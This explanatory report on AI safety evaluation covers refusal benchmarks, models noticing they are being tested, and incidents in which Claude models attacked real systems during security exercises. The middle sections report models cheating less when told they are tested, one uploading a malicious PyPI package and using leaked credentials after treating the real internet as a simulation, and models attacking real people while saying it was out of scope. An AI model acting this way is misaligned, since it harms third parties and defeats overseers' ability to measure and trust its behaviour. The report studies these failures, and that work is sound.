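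Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed which risks 210 safety benchmarks cover, how they measure those risks and how they connect the results to real harm. Of these benchmarks, 68% use isolated exchanges of one message and one reply. Such a test gives little evidence of how a model would respond to a user who works up to a dangerous request over many messages, or how it would behave as an agent working alone for hours. In 81% of the benchmarks, the designers specified both the risks and the prompts in advance, and only two benchmarks looked for unforeseen dangers. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity.

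A refusal rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

frequency of harmful replies = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

The paper's example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 95.1% of its hateful ones. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm and hateful requests make up about 0.05% and 0.14% of all requests. The formula gives about 11 harmful replies per million requests for self-harm and 69 for hate. The figures for violence and sexual content are both above 1,000 per million, although the paper seems to have swapped the two categories' shares of requests in its table. The formula assumes that real harmful requests are as easy to recognise as the benchmark's, so the true figures could be much higher.

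### Does a refusal score measure one thing?

Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often agree only weakly. In an October 2026 audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues looked for the same problem inside a single benchmark, asking whether a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is one trait. From HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five benchmarks, they chose the four that might measure this trait. On three of them, nearly every model passed nearly every item, so the scores could not distinguish the models. That left HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%.

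The audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models had graded every reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave full marks. They then hid a fifth of the results and, like Desai and colleagues, used item response theory to predict them, first with one trait per model and then with several.

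The table gives the prediction error (log-loss; lower is better). The last column converts it into the typical probability that the method gave to the actual outcome.

| Assumption | Log-loss | Probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, allowing for items that even weak models often pass | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 | 77% |
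| Seven traits, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

More than half of the improvement came from the allowance in the second row, which still uses a single trait. The evidence against a single trait is therefore the smaller gap between 0.322 and 0.258, but this is still about nine times the variation between repeated trials.

Suppose a safety test has 398 requests, 100 of which ask for copyrighted text. One model reproduces the text in all 100 cases and refuses everything else. Another refuses all the copyright requests but helps with 100 of the other 298. Both score about 75%, but only the second would help a criminal.

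Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Models with similar overall refusal scores still differed by developer on a few items. Most of these differences disappeared when the comparison matched models on the same kind of request, so they probably came from averaging over different behaviours. The sample is small, many of the models are related, and weaker models might give a different result on the three benchmarks that nearly every model passed. HarmBench can still support narrower claims, such as how often a model refuses direct requests.

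### When the model notices the test

An Android app is the same file in a test set and in an app store, but some malware behaves differently under analysis. Similarly, a language model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then act differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a striking figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure does not show that the model behaves worse in ordinary use. But it makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret. Let s be the share of cases in which a model suspects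 a test, and let m₁ and m₂ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and does not suspect one:

overall rate = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₂

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it does not. With s at 96%, the test gives a rate of 1.8%. If the model suspected a test in only 10% of real use, the rate there would be 18.1%. If m₁ and m₂ were equal, the test would be accurate whatever the value of s. So the important question is how much suspicion changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed:

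- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it.
- *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test also refused more and got inflated safety scores.
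- Knecht and colleagues found that such statements have little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

These results may all be right, since the models differ. They mostly concern awareness that a model puts into words, so they can miss a great deal. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations correctly 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

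Test awareness does seem to matter for the newest Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic based this on tools that read the model's internal activity. It gave little indication of whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much, and readers need to know both to correct the score.

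A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour may change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, which peralice chose because it had shown the clearest effect before. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's full set of such environments, but it also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, so these tests may make it look more honest than it is.

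### When the model takes real systems for a test

A model can also behave worse because it thinks its situation is not real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

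In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' automatic scanners, installed it. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's database. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

Anthropic first said in July that the models had mistaken real targets for parts of the exercise. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards seeing the targets that way. Its researchers showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 incident one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

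The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. When they added stronger evidence that the internet was real near the decision to upload the package to PyPI, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload.

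The other models made different mistakes. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise without checking. Signs that the model lacked permission sharply reduced its attacks, but clearer signs that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A test that measured only whether a model can tell what is real would have missed this fault.

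In one replay, Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task just before Mythos 5's next action, and the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped 40% of the time. A benchmark of single exchanges would measure something closer to the 90% rate.

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in AISI's own tests in July 2026, which deliberately included internet access. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reconstructed one of these attacks in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an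 attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every run. Five of the six other models compared showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, though its size depended on how the question was worded.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models which suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. Suspecting a simulation can therefore push behaviour in the opposite direction from suspecting an alignment test, and a single rate of evaluation awareness would hide this. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes recognising a capability test from recognising a safety test.

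Simulated tests are hard to interpret for the same reason. When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model said that the systems, or the people it dealt with, were fake. Since this was true in the simulation, the behaviour might not carry over to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting it as important evidence of misalignment. The incidents support this recommendation, since models had also concluded that real systems were fake and caused harm.

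### Making tests more like use

Researchers can take test cases from real use. AISI's RealityTest, from June 2026, checks whether AI systems admit to being AI, using questions based on how real users ask in five languages, in text and speech. This should remove some of the artificial wording that lets AI systems recognise tests, but RealityTest covers only one narrow behaviour. The best evidence that a test matches real use is a direct comparison with real traffic, as in Anthropic's published refusal rates for its classifiers. Such comparisons are much harder for rare, serious misbehaviour.

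Another approach is to simulate a whole job. AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI company. Neither spontaneously tried to. AISI warns that the models may have recognised the test and that it covered only a limited number of scenarios. Even convincing simulations can stop working as models improve. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

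Tests on live systems are more realistic, but mistakes there can harm others. AISI had given agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that after an incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened that access, and added monitoring while tests run.

A fourth approach leaves the test unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activations to suppress its awareness of being tested. Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to act differently when it recognised a test, so they knew how it would behave with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that the adjustment made the model behave that way during the test too. Awareness that arises without such training may be harder to suppress. Apollo Research (2026)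 argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this work. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from that access, but the argument is sound, because nobody can adjust activations through an ordinary chat window.

### Assessors inside the laboratory

Outsiders with access to a company's records can study what its models did in real work, without needing a convincing simulation. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give the evaluator METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

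The arrangement helped before METR had published anything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering records to share with METR, it discovered a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. This one case shows that outside scrutiny can uncover past failures, but not that assessors can predict new ones.

Access alone does not solve evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Access also depends on the company's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release.
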